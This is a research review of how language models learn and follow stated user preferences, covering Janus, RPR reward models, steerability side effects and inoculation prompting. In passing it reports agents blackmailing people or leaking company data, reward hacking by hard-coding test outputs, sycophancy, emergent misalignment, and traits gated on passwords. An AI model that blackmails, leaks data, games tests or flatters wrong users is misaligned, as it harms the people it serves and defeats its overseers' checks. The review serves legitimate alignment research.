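In all of these tests, the model is given the new preference when someone uses it. A developer may also want a model to apply a fixed set of preferences in new situations. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic write long specifications of how their models should behave, then fine-tune the models on examples of that behaviour. Anthropic lists cases where this approach failed and language model agents blackmailed people or leaked company information in scenarios unlike those in their alignment training.

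In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues start from the idea that examples leave the intended lesson open. To address this, they add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its specification and explain the reasons for it. These documents include internal memos, research reports and blog posts, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. The model therefore reads about the principles before it sees the examples meant to illustrate them.

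The programming request shows why this might matter. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on many examples of bare code given in reply to programming requests. The model could learn that programmers dislike explanations, or that an answer should never contain more than the user asked for. Both rules fit every example, but they lead to different answers when someone asks for a recipe. Write $h_1$ and $h_2$ for the two rules, $D$ for the examples and $s$ for the documents. If the model learned by Bayes' rule, it would weigh the two rules like this:

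$$\frac{P(h_1\mid D,s)}{P(h_2\mid D,s)} = \frac{P(D\mid h_1)}{P(D\mid h_2)} \times \frac{P(h_1\mid s)}{P(h_2\mid s)}.$$

When both rules explain the examples equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, and adding more examples of the same kind doesn't change it. The choice between the rules then depends on the text the model was trained on earlier. This calculation only loosely resembles real training, but it shows how a written reason could affect which rule a model learns even when the examples stay the same.

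Li and colleagues report an effect of this kind. In their summary, two models with identical fine-tuning can generalise differently because of the documents they trained on first. This supports the idea that a model can learn something different from the same examples when it has already learned the reason behind them, even if the reason isn't in the input next to each example. The method is less suited to users with conflicting tastes, because the documents give the model one set of preferences, while Janus and RewardAnything can receive a different set with every request.

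## How finely do the models tell one preference from another?

A model can follow a new preference clumsily. If a user asks for a shorter explanation of the string function, the model might shorten it but also drop the one helpful example and switch to a stiffer tone.

Researchers have tested for finer control in several ways. In RPR, a change in context reverses which response is preferred, and the reward model has to pick the other one. Other tests use less direct context. For example, a message might mention that the user starts a programming course on Monday, without asking for explanations. Some tests put several wishes into one message and check whether the response satisfies all of them. Others measure what else changes when a user asks for one change. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so no single score shows how finely it tells preferences apart.

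### From a plain criterion to a whole person

Pitis and colleagues used the same test prompts and responses with criteria, scenarios and user profiles. A profile is the least direct of the three, because the same paragraph about a user's tastes is used for every prompt. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model picked the right response.

| Model | Criterion | Scenario | Profile (average of five users) |
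|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM | 86.7% | 74.9% | 70.7% |
| Mistral RM trained on RPR | 98.5% | 96.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 85.0% | 74.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 73.8% |

Accuracy falls as the context becomes less direct, but the largest drop doesn't come at the same step for every model. The four models without RPR training lost between 10 and 15 points on scenarios, which only imply the criterion. They lost at most 4 more from scenarios to profiles, and Llama 3 8B Instruct gained a little. The trained reward model lost only 2 points on scenarios, then 16 on profiles. It was trained on thousands of scenarios and no profiles, so some of its skill with implied preferences is probably specific to the scenario format. On profiles it was barely ahead of Llama 3 70B Instruct, which had no such training but is ten times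 larger.

The profile scores also rest on weaker labels. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 20 profiles and judged 40 pairs on behalf of each invented user, with each pair shown in both orders. Pitis and colleagues dropped four profiles for which more than a fifth of the verdicts changed with the order, then chose five of the rest that disagreed often enough with one another. Up to 20% of a remaining profile's verdicts could therefore depend on order alone, and at that rate someone who applied the profile perfectly would match only about 90% of the labels. The researchers' blind checks covered criteria and scenarios but not these labels.

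GPT-4 Turbo matched its own profile labels only 73.8% of the time. To produce the labels, it reasoned about the two responses side by side before choosing one. In the test, it rated each response alone from 1 to 10, without reasoning, and Pitis and colleagues broke ties at random. How a model judges responses can evidently matter as much as whether it understands the user.

The average also hides large differences between users. These are the trained reward model's scores with and without each profile:

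| User | Main tastes | No profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ethics, culture and scientific detail | 64.9% | 80.8% |
| 2 | Precise facts, no padding | 78.0% | 91.8% |
| 3 | Imaginative but simple explanations | 31.3% | 81.5% |
| 4 | Stories, poetic language, emotion | 37.0% | 80.1% |
| 5 | Practicality, low cost, inclusivity, privacy, some humour | 53.0% | 67.2% |

The second user has the highest score, but the model already favoured most of that user's choices by default. The third user's result is more impressive, because the profile moved the model from mostly wrong to mostly right. The fifth user was hardest. That profile lists many preferences but rarely ranks them, so it may often not settle which option the user would choose, and a person reading it might struggle too.

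### Instructions that go against the model's habits

Pitis and colleagues also gave the models two instructions that should overturn their usual rankings. One set up a game of nonsense, in which responses should make no sense and ratings should be random, and the other was the request for bad examples. They tested both on Preference Bench and on 1,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two chatbots.

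Scores on these tests mean something different because the labels still record which response was better in the ordinary sense. Under the nonsense instruction, ratings should be unrelated to quality, so the ideal agreement with the labels is 50%. Under the bad-examples instruction, agreement should be low, ideally 100% minus the model's usual agreement. The table shows agreement with the Chatbot Arena votes.

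| Model | No instruction | Nonsense (ideal 50%) | Bad examples | Bad examples, if fully followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 72.7% | 54.3% | 69.8% | 27.3% |
| Prometheus-2 | 70.6% | 68.5% | 61.8% | 29.4% |
| Mistral RM | 77.6% | 66.7% | 64.8% | 22.4% |
| Mistral RM trained on RPR | 77.2% | 53.5% | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.8% | 45.2% | 35.2% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 28.0% |

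Several models mostly kept their usual ranking. A rough estimate of how often a model changed its mind makes the bad-examples column easier to compare. Let $a$ be its normal agreement with the votes and $b$ its agreement under the instruction. If it reverses a share $f$ of its verdicts, regardless of whether they were right, then

$$b = a(1-f) + (1-a)f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = \frac{a-b}{2a-1}.$$

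By this estimate, Llama 3 8B Instruct reversed about 6% of its verdicts and Mistral RM 23%. Training on RPR raised Mistral RM's figure to 47%, while the two large models reached about 75%. On Preference Bench, the trained Mistral RM matched the large models at about 75%. Training on reversals therefore helped a lot, but on real human votes the trained model still failed to follow a blunt instruction about half the time.

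The nonsense column is harder to interpret because a model can reach 50% in several ways. GPT-4 Turbo may have given both responses the lowest mark for making sense, so that the random tie-break produced its 50%. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 28.9% under the same instruction on Preference Bench, well below the ideal 50%. It seems to have rewarded the less sensible response and overlooked the request for random ratings. Prometheus-2 made a different mistake by mostly ignoring the instruction, and scored 87.6%.

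Almost nobody wants deliberately bad answers, but the test shows whether a written context can override what a model learned from ordinary preference pairs. A model can serve a user with unusual tastes only if the context can do this.

### Do the answers themselves differ?

Lee and colleagues compared the answers that Janus and two other models gave to the same request under three different system messages. They measured overlap with ROUGE-L, the same measure of shared wording they used for the messages. Janus's answers overlapped least, averaging 0.23, compared with 0.26 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.28 for GPT-4 Turbo.

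A model that picked a style at random for each answer would also have low overlap, so low overlap doesn't prove that the answers fit the preferences better. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overlap of the three, yet it scored above Janus on Multifaceted Bench (with itself as the judge). The experiment also lacks a baseline for how much two of Janus's answers overlap under the same message, which matters because language models usually vary their answers when run twice on the same input. If that figure were also about 0.23, the messages would have made no measurable difference to the wording.

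A more direct test would give people the three answers to a request and ask them to match each answer to its message. Lee and colleagues had people compare Janus's answers with those of other models. This comparison shows which model's answer fits a message better, but not how well Janus distinguishes one message from another.

Answer length also complicates the comparison. Janus's answers were longer on average than even GPT-4 Turbo's, which Lee and colleagues attribute to supervised fine-tuning on long answers, and a longer answer can cover more of a four-part message. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses ordinary requests, Janus's length-corrected win rate was 26.9%, compared with 17.1% for Mistral 7B Instruct, so length can't explain all of Janus's advantage on general questions. Lee and colleagues report no such correction for Multifaceted Bench, the benchmark that includes the preferences.

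Janus's answers match the reference answers in length overall, but this doesn't show whether Janus writes short answers for the users who want them. The spread of lengths could be the same even if Janus gave short answers to the wrong users.

### Several wishes, and wishes that conflict

On Multifaceted Bench, a single score for the whole response can't show which of the message's four preferences the model missed. Tests with instructions that a response clearly follows or breaks are more informative here.

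Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, collected system prompts that people wrote for custom assistants on OpenAI's GPT Store and on HuggingChat. The prompts contained an average of 5.1 "guardrails", which the paper defines as instructions that a response can objectively pass or fail, such as answering only in English. Being humorous doesn't count as a guardrail, so tests of guardrails leave out much of what people mean by taste.

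One test added between 1 and 20 rules to the prompt of a text adventure game. Each rule required certain words under a certain condition. None of the rules conflicted, and nobody tried to trick the models. Even so, the pass rates of all five models, including the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, fell towards zero as the number of rules increased.

The chance of following every instruction falls as instructions are added, partly because of simple arithmetic. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) measured how often GPT-4o followed 15 kinds of instruction given one at a time. The average was about 90%. GPT-4o always included a title or avoided commas when told to, but it wrote the required number of sentences only 73% of the time. If success on each instruction were independent of the others, it would follow all of ten such instructions only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the time.

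The scoring method also matters. Kutomanov's review, *Instruction Capacity* (2026), reports that with ten instructions at once, a model judge passed 65.7% of answers, while a program that checked each instruction passed 21.3%. Scores on Multifaceted Bench may also be too generous, because it relies on a model judge and tests preferences that no program can check.

A system message can also conflict with the user's request. In one of Mu and colleagues' examples, the system message sets up an assistant that writes sales emails and avoids other subjects. A user who can't cancel an Apple TV subscription asks for an email complaining to Tim Cook. GPT-4o kept to its role and asked for details of a product to sell, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the email.

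The table shows pass rates on four of the test sets. Some of the handwritten requests fit the system message and others go against it. The distractor conversations are full of examples of an unrelated task. In System-Rules, users try to make the model break a rule, and in TensorTrust they try to get past an access code or steal it.

| Model | Handwritten | Distractors | System-Rules | TensorTrust |
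|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 65.3% | 54.6% | 91.7% | 85.6% |
| o3-mini | 83.3% | 81.5% | 93.5% | 84.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 47.3% | 61.9% | 54.9% | 55.5% |
| The same, after further training | 66.9% | 81.0% | 83.2% | 78.5% |

Mu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models are especially good at finding the relevant instruction in a long conversation, but less clearly better at resolving conflicts. The figures fit this interpretation, but GPT-4o had little room for improvement on System-Rules, and the two models differ in more than reasoning.

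The further training combined supervised fine-tuning with DPO. Some of the data, including 10,000 of the roughly 30,000 preference pairs, came from the Multifaceted Collection. Training on stated preferences may therefore have helped a small model follow a different kind of system message, but Mu and colleagues didn't test the Multifaceted Collection data separately.

They also improved the original Llama model without any training. The method, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system message and exaggerates the difference. With $x$ for the request, $z$ for the system message and $y$ for the next piece of text, each candidate receives the score

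$$\log p(y\mid x) + \gamma\,\big[\log p(y\mid x,z) - \log p(y\mid x)\big].$$

At $\gamma = 1$ the model behaves as normal, and higher values give the message more weight. The pass rate rose from 47.3% to 57.7% on the handwritten requests and from 61.9% to 78.8% on the distractors. Mu and colleagues used the best setting for each test, which overstates the method's benefit. Still, the gain suggests that the model had often recognised what the message asked for but given it too little weight.

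Newer models can handle more requirements at once. In Kutomanov's review, GPT-5 had the best result on AdvancedIF, passing an average of 77.9% of expert-written dialogues. Each dialogue has up to 20 criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. The strongest recent models should therefore have little trouble following a handful of compatible preferences, as in a typical Janus message, as long as the preferences are clear enough to check.

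The models are still sensitive to wording. One test in the review gave models the same task in several versions, with the instruction rephrased or a distraction added, and gave credit only for solving every version. The score of the most robust model, GPT-5, fell by 18.3%. Models also still follow instructions less reliably as conversations get longer. In SEQUOR, a 2026 test built on constraints from real conversations, compliance fell by more than 11% over 50 turns with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several at once.

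Models can also follow only so many rules at once. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave models between 10 and 160 rules, either in the system message or in the user's turn. By 80 rules, according to Kutomanov, almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one, in either position. Few users have 80 preferences, but the rules in a developer's system message, a user's saved instructions and the request itself can add up.

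### Changing only what the user asked for

A response can satisfy every stated wish and still change things the user wanted left alone. Most of the tests above would miss this, because they score only what the message mentions.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured such side effects by asking models to rewrite texts. They placed each text in a space with four dimensions (reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length), each scored from 0 to 1 by a fixed formula. Write $\mathbf{s}$ for the position of the source text, $\mathbf{t}$ for the position the user wants and $\mathbf{o}$ for that of the model's output. The steering error is the distance $\|\mathbf{t}-\mathbf{o}\|$ by which the model misses. Chang and colleagues split the miss into a part along the requested direction, $(\mathbf{t}-\mathbf{o})_\parallel$,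 and a part at right angles to it, $(\mathbf{t}-\mathbf{o})_\perp$:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\|(\mathbf{t}-\mathbf{o})_\parallel\|}{\|\mathbf{t}-\mathbf{s}\|}, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\|(\mathbf{t}-\mathbf{o})_\perp\|}{\|\mathbf{o}-\mathbf{s}\|}.$$

Miscalibration is how far the model fell short of or overshot the requested change, as a share of that change. The side-effect score, which the paper calls orthogonality, compares the unwanted change with the total distance the text moved.

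For example, suppose a text starts at 0.3 for both reading difficulty and formality, and a user wants the difficulty at 0.6 with the formality unchanged. The model returns a text at 0.5 for both. It has made two thirds of the requested change in difficulty, so miscalibration is 0.33. It has also raised formality by 0.2. The steering error is about 0.22, and the side-effect score is 0.71 because formality changed as much as difficulty did.

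Chang and colleagues tested models up to GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 on 64 texts with 32 goals each, using requests such as "make this slightly more formal". Larger models were better at judging how much to change, with miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly improved with size, and Llama 3.3 70B had the best median side-effect score in its family, at 0.718. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and the results may not hold for the much stronger models released since.

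When asked for a harder text, Llama 3.3 70B also made it more formal, presumably because difficult texts usually are. It therefore did worse on requests that go against this association, such as a harder but less formal text. Its steering error was 0.535 on these requests and 0.404 on requests to raise or lower both together. This matters for stated preferences because a written statement is most useful to people with unusual combinations of tastes.

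Telling the model to change nothing else didn't solve the problem, but generating several versions and keeping the one with the lowest steering error worked better. The best of four attempts by Llama 3.1 8B had a median error of 0.404, slightly below GPT-4.1's 0.429 from a single attempt. So the small model could produce suitable rewrites, but rarely on the first try. Selecting versions this way requires a formula for measuring the error, which exists for text length but not for most tastes.

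Chang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning to reduce the steering error directly, using only reading difficulty and formality. In a test where the model had to change one of the two, the average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, nearly all because the amount of change was closer to what was requested. The side-effect score rose from 0.147 to 0.160. The initial score was low partly because the untrained model had copied the text unchanged in 13% of cases, which avoids side effects but does not help the user.

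Before training, side effects were worse for requests that moved difficulty and formality in opposite directions than for requests that moved them in the same direction. Chang and colleagues are also encouraged that this gap almost vanished after training, but it closed mainly because side effects got worse for the same-direction requests. The score for those requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while the score for opposed requests fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

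A preference about form can also affect whether an answer is correct. Kutomanov describes a 2026 experiment by Mittal that combined formatting requirements with other tasks. One model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell from 93% to 27% when it also had to meet a formatting requirement. That is an extreme case, but a benchmark that scored only the format would have recorded it as a success.

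More detailed statements can reduce some unintended behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) used an automated search to find unwanted habits that models had learned from their training data. When the search included the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, it found far fewer of these habits, though some remained. The detailed descriptions of good behaviour may have helped the models choose the intended response, or simply having a long text before the request may have suppressed the habits.

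## How does the model behave when no preference is stated?

Someone who wants a function that compares two strings will usually ask for it without saying whether they want an explanation. A model trained on stated preferences then has to answer without the kind of message that came with its training examples. Researchers have found that this training can make the model a better assistant in general, so that it answers well anyway, but can also teach it to do some things only on request, because its training inputs always stated a preference for them.

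### Where the learning goes

A simplified model shows how both can happen. Take a single trait, such as adding an explanation to code. Suppose the model shows it with probability $\sigma(b+w)$ when a certain message comes before the request and $\sigma(b)$ when no message does. Here $b$ is the model's default tendency and $w$ is the effect of the message. Training on responses that have the trait minimises $L = -\log\sigma(b+w)$, and the push on both quantities is the same:

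$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = 1 - \sigma(b+w).$$

Let $b$ start at −7, so that the trait appears by default about 0.1% of the time, and let training continue until it appears in 95% of responses to the training prompts.

| Messages in training | Effect of the message before training | Trait afterwards, with no message |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95% |
| One fixed message, unrelated to the trait | 0 | 12% |
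| Nine different messages, unrelated to the trait | 0 | 88% |
| One fixed message that asks for the trait | 10 | 0.1% |

When training uses one unrelated message, half of the learning goes into that message's own effect, $w$, and is lost when the message is removed. When training uses nine, the default changes at every step but each message's own effect changes at only a ninth of the steps, so most of the learning goes into the default. If a message already produces the trait, there is almost nothing left to learn, and the default stays where it was.

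Real networks are far more complicated, but the sketch suggests what to expect from a dataset like the Multifaceted Collection. Nearly all its answers share some qualities, such as being accurate and well organised, whatever the message, so these should carry over to requests without a message. Only some messages ask for bare code, so the model should mostly limit bare code to those messages. A developer would normally want both results.

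### Janus without its messages

Lee and colleagues tested models on Multifaceted Bench with and without the system messages that state preferences. Without them, Janus's score fell only slightly, although every example in its training data had a system message. GPT-4 Turbo's score also fell little and was the highest in both conditions, while Mistral 7B Instruct's fell much more. Training on stated preferences therefore doesn't seem to have made Janus unusually dependent on them.

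The small drop also fits the earlier point that a good general answer can satisfy much of a rubric. If the judge still used the rubrics here, Janus was graded on preferences it hadn't been given, so much of its score probably reflects general quality.

Lee and colleagues also tested Janus on three benchmarks of ordinary requests, where model judges assess general helpfulness. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates against a fixed baseline model, corrected for response length.

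| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench (0 to 10) | Arena Hard (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1% | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9% | 7.6 | 17.9 |
| Janus | 26.9% | 7.7 | 20.9 |

Janus leads narrowly on all three benchmarks. If the scores behave like simple proportions, its 4-point lead over Llama on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts is a little under two standard errors, and its 3-point lead on Arena Hard's 500 prompts is slightly more than one. Its lead on MT-Bench is negligible.

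Stated preferences may not explain these leads, because Janus learned from answers by GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model. On MT-Bench, the version trained on the same tailored answers without any messages scored 7.61, level with Llama. It beat Mistral's own instruction-tuned model by 0.38 points, so about three quarters of Janus's 0.51-point lead over that model appeared without any stated preferences in the input. Lee and colleagues give no such comparison for AlpacaEval or Arena Hard.

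Janus also seems to write long answers by default. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 27.8% before correcting for length and slightly lower after, while Mistral's rose from 14.7% to 17.1%.

Training changed Janus's default opinions less than it changed those of Mistral's model. Lee and colleagues compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions about opinions and personality with those of people in the United States and Japan. Both models' answers were less similar to people's than the base model's were, but the drop was about half as large for Janus. Training on many different preferences may have helped preserve a range of views, although the two models' training differed in many other ways.

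### Reward models without context

Evidence suggests that training reward models on contexts leaves their default behavior roughly unchanged. Pitis and colleagues tested Mistral RM without context and found that training on RPR raised its accuracy by 2 points on RewardBench and lowered it by 0.4 points on both the Chatbot Arena votes and HHH. The last two tests are too small for a 0.4-point drop to be meaningful.

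The RPR pairs are unlikely to have improved the model's default behavior, since neither response in a pair is better overall. The ordinary UltraFeedback comparisons in the training mixture may have kept it from getting worse, and they may also explain the gain on RewardBench.

### Naming a trait to keep it out of the default

The clearest evidence that a message can confine what a model learns comes from inoculation prompting, a method that two groups developed separately and published in October 2025. When training data contains an unwanted trait, the developer adds an instruction to show that trait to the training prompts. After training, the developer removes the instruction, and the model shows the trait much less than if it had been trained without the instruction.

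Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters, then tested it on ordinary chat requests. When every training example included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

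They also tried a dataset in which half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, which is closer to the case of users with conflicting preferences. With no instructions in the data, the model learned to reply in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the team added an instruction only to the Spanish half, the model reliably replied in French when given no instruction, because the examples without an instruction had set the default. By the same logic, a developer who labels the bare-code answers and leaves the explanatory ones unlabelled should expect a model that explains by default, even if half the data is bare code.

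The method also works on traits that the training data shows only indirectly. Fine-tuning on something narrow, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues found that even harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, could cause it. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples mainly reduced the malice that the instruction described. By default, the models showed much less general bad behaviour, but they still showed the odd tastes or wrote insecure code.

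The meaning of the instruction matters. For insecure code, an instruction mentioning that the model's code often has a subtle error prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, but a nearly identical instruction mentioning only that users often ask for code did not.

The other group (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2, on programs that cheated by returning a fixed value that passed the one visible test. They found that asking for this cheating in the training prompts made the model cheat less afterwards and solve more problems correctly. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model did better than before training, even though every training example was a cheat. It had presumably learned from those examples to write valid code and follow instructions.

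Small changes in wording could undo the effect. In an experiment on sycophancy, where the model learns to agree with users who are wrong, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but the same instruction with "Respond" in place of "Behave" did not. Training with instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly failed to reduce agreement with wrong answers.

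Tan and colleagues suggest that a good instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. The same happens in the simplified model when the message already produces the trait. Wichers and colleagues found supporting evidence in four of five cases, where instructions that produced the trait more before training tended to work better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth case doesn't fit, because none of their instructions made the original Qwen 2 cheat, yet all of them helped when used in training, and unrelated instructions did much worse. Perhaps the model learned to follow the instruction early enough in training for it to matter.

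*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that, before training, models often didn't give harmful advice when instructed to, possibly because they refused. The team wrote ten versions of the instruction and chose the most effective, which describes the model as a wicked adviser.

### When wanted behaviour disappears too

A fixed message can also confine traits that the developer wants to keep. The Spanish instruction made GPT-4.1 somewhat worse at learning to use capitals, but it did not have this effect on a smaller Qwen model. Riché and Warncke named this effect conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (February 2026). They found that even an arbitrary prompt can prevent a trait from appearing later if every training example includes that prompt. An unrelated message has much the same effect in the simplified model.

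Some of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come from changing the prompt between training and testing, regardless of the prompt's content. This can't explain all of it, because unrelated instructions worked poorly in the coding experiment. When Riché and Warncke rephrased the instruction from one example to the next, wanted traits came back, but unwanted ones also became more common. This again fits the simplified model, in which varying the messages means that whatever remains to be learned mostly changes the default behavior.

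Unwanted traits can also return under prompts that don't ask for them. Tan and colleagues still got misaligned answers from an inoculated model by giving it a system message about the code it writes, although no such message appeared in training. A model that looks safe under a standard prompt can therefore misbehave under another harmless one.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduce both problems by adding the inoculation instruction to most, but not all, of the data. They leave it off a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one, and give these a variety of prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait. Clean examples made up 5% of the dataset, but the team repeated them until they filled 25% of the training.

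They tested six combinations of model and traits, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In all six, the method made the unwanted trait rarer under unrelated prompts than inoculating every example did, and on average it preserved more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples with the inoculation instruction still attached helped less, so part of the gain came from changing the prompt. The clean examples also had to show the wanted behaviour. When the wanted trait was speaking French and the clean replies weren't in French, the model used hardly any more French than before training.

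The experiments used responses that the team had built to be clean or mixed, and sorting real data would be harder. Putting mixed examples among the clean ones by mistake made the unwanted trait much more common, while the opposite mistake did little damage.

A developer could apply the same idea to stated preferences by including some requests without a message and answering them as the model should by default. The Multifaceted Collection has no such examples, but the ordinary comparisons in Pitis and colleagues' training mixture are of this kind. However, these inoculation experiments all used supervised fine-tuning, and training on preference pairs may have different effects.

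### Making the message unnecessary

A developer may instead want a preference to apply all the time, without spending part of every input on a message. Context distillation trains a model to behave as if a message were present. The developer has the model answer requests with the message $z$ in its input, then deletes the message and trains the model on those answers. With $p_0$ for the original model and $p_\theta$ for the one in training, the aim is to minimise

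$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x,z)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first and is zero when they match. Inoculation adds a message to responses that were there already, so that a trait depends on the message. Context distillation removes the message that produced the responses, so that the trait no longer depends on it.

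Leaving a preference implicit in the training data suits a preference that should hold for every user. If preferences conflict, the model can only learn a blend of them, as did the version of Janus trained on tailored answers without the system messages that stated each preference.

Deleting a message from the training data can also make a bad trait permanent. Tan and colleagues mention a case study in which removing explanatory context led to more reward hacking, the kind of cheating seen in the coding experiment.

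### The cost of obedience

If a model shows a trait only in response to a certain message, anyone who can write that message can elicit the trait. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of their six models more likely to follow instructions asking for the unwanted behaviour. One of the two, Qwen 2.5, also became more willing to follow harmful requests generally. They suggest adding training examples in which the model refuses.

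Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried two other remedies. In one, they replaced up to half of the bad responses under the inoculation instruction with clean ones, and the trait became rarer under that instruction roughly in proportion. In the other, they made the trait depend on a password as well as the instruction. Wrong or slightly altered passwords produced much less of the trait, and a developer could strip the real password from unauthorised requests. But they didn't search systematically, as an attacker would, for other prompts that might trigger the trait.

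Janus has a broader version of this problem because it is designed to follow whatever preference it receives. Lee and colleagues responded by including a harmlessness value in every training message, but they defined the category loosely. It covers morality and trustworthiness but also correct grammar, up-to-date facts and avoiding data loss. Because every message includes some form of harmlessness, the data should contain few if any cases where a message states a harmful preference and the response declines to follow it, so Janus had little chance to learn how to handle one.

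On 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, which are openings that tend to lead to offensive text, Janus had a 6% probability of producing something toxic, compared with 11% for Mistral 7B Instruct and 12% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. This is a good result for ordinary use, but the prompts don't include a system message that asks for abuse, so we can infer little about how Janus would respond to one.

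Janus did about as well as similar models of the time on tests of social bias, but none did very well. Given pairs of sentences that differ in whether they fit a stereotype, Janus favoured the stereotype 67.7% of the time, the same as Mistral's model and slightly more than Llama (64.5%). An unbiased model would score 50%. When a question gave too little information to choose between two people, Janus correctly declined to choose only 8% of the time. Llama did no better, while Google's Gemma 2 9B correctly declined 42% of the time.

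Lee and colleagues acknowledge that letting users specify preferences freely may make a model easier to jailbreak. They recommend more safety data and a separate moderation model, such as Llama Guard, to catch harmful content.

Another option is to limit who can state a preference. By 2024, companies such as Anthropic and Mistral let developers set the system message, and ChatGPT let users save standing instructions. A model can also learn an instruction hierarchy, in which a developer's instructions take priority over a user's. This hierarchy helps when a user tries to override a developer's safety rule, but not when the developer's own message contains the harmful preference.

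## What can stand in for a preference nobody wrote down?

When a preference pair comes without a reason, the annotator or user cannot always supply one afterwards. Researchers have tried inferring a written profile from a user's past choices, describing the user with a list of numbers, training models to produce the reasons behind choices, and building pairs in which the reason is obvious.

### A profile from a few choices

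Pitis and colleagues tested whether a language model can infer a user's tastes from their choices. GPT-4 Turbo played each of the five invented users from the profile test and chose between two responses to each of 32 training prompts. It then received some of these choices without the user's profile and wrote a new profile. To write it, the model grouped the choices by what they had in common, drafted a description, checked it for gaps and errors, and revised it. The reward model trained on RPR then used the new profile to predict the same user's choices on the test prompts.

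Average accuracy rose from 52.8% with no profile to 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, 69.6% with one from eight, and 76.2% with one from 32. The original profiles gave 80.3%, so two choices recovered 40% of their benefit and 32 recovered about 85%. With two choices, accuracy depended heavily on which two GPT-4 Turbo received, and the average had an error of about 5 points, compared with 1 point for 32 choices.

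Users with unusual tastes gained the most. For the user who likes imaginative explanations, two choices raised accuracy from 31.3% to 55.5%. For the user with many unranked preferences, 32 choices raised accuracy only from 53.0% to 60.5%. That user's preferences were hard to infer, just as the profile was hard to apply.

How many choices a profile needs depends on how much each one reveals. Suppose a user has one of two possible tastes, equally likely at the start, and picks the response that fits their taste with probability $q$. Each choice then shifts the log odds towards the true taste by an average of

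$$(2q-1)\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Being 95% sure requires log odds of $\log 19$, or about 2.94. On average, two choices are enough to reach that if $q$ is 0.9, but it takes about 36 if $q$ is 0.6.

The RPR pairs are probably near the easy end of this range, because the two responses in each pair suit different criteria and a model playing a fixed character should choose between them fairly consistently. Ordinary pairs often differ mainly in quality, so a choice between them reveals little about anyone's taste, and real people are less predictable than such a model.

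The test was also easy because GPT-4 Turbo had written the original profiles using the same instructions, each from 20 pairs whose winners the researchers had picked at random. The users therefore had tastes that this procedure can put into words, which may not be true of real people.

### A reason written after the verdict

Pitis and colleagues also added criteria to 1,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users don't say why they prefer a response. In one version, GPT-4 Turbo received the request and both responses, chose a winner, and wrote a criterion that would lead another judge to the same choice. In the other, it also received the user's vote and wrote the criterion the user had most likely applied. The table shows how often each model then agreed with the votes.

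| Model | No criterion | Criterion written without the vote | Criterion written with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM | 77.6% | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| Mistral RM trained on RPR | 77.2% | 78.1% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.8% | 78.8% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 77.1% | 85.8% |

The criterion may simply reveal which response was picked, in which case the 90.9% would not show that a missing criterion explains most of the reward model's errors. Somebody could choose between the two responses to the string request by tossing a coin. If the coin picks the bare function, GPT-4 Turbo can write "Gives working code without extra text". If it picks the other response, GPT-4 Turbo can write "Explains how the code works". A reward model given that criterion will predict the vote correctly, even though the voter had no preference.

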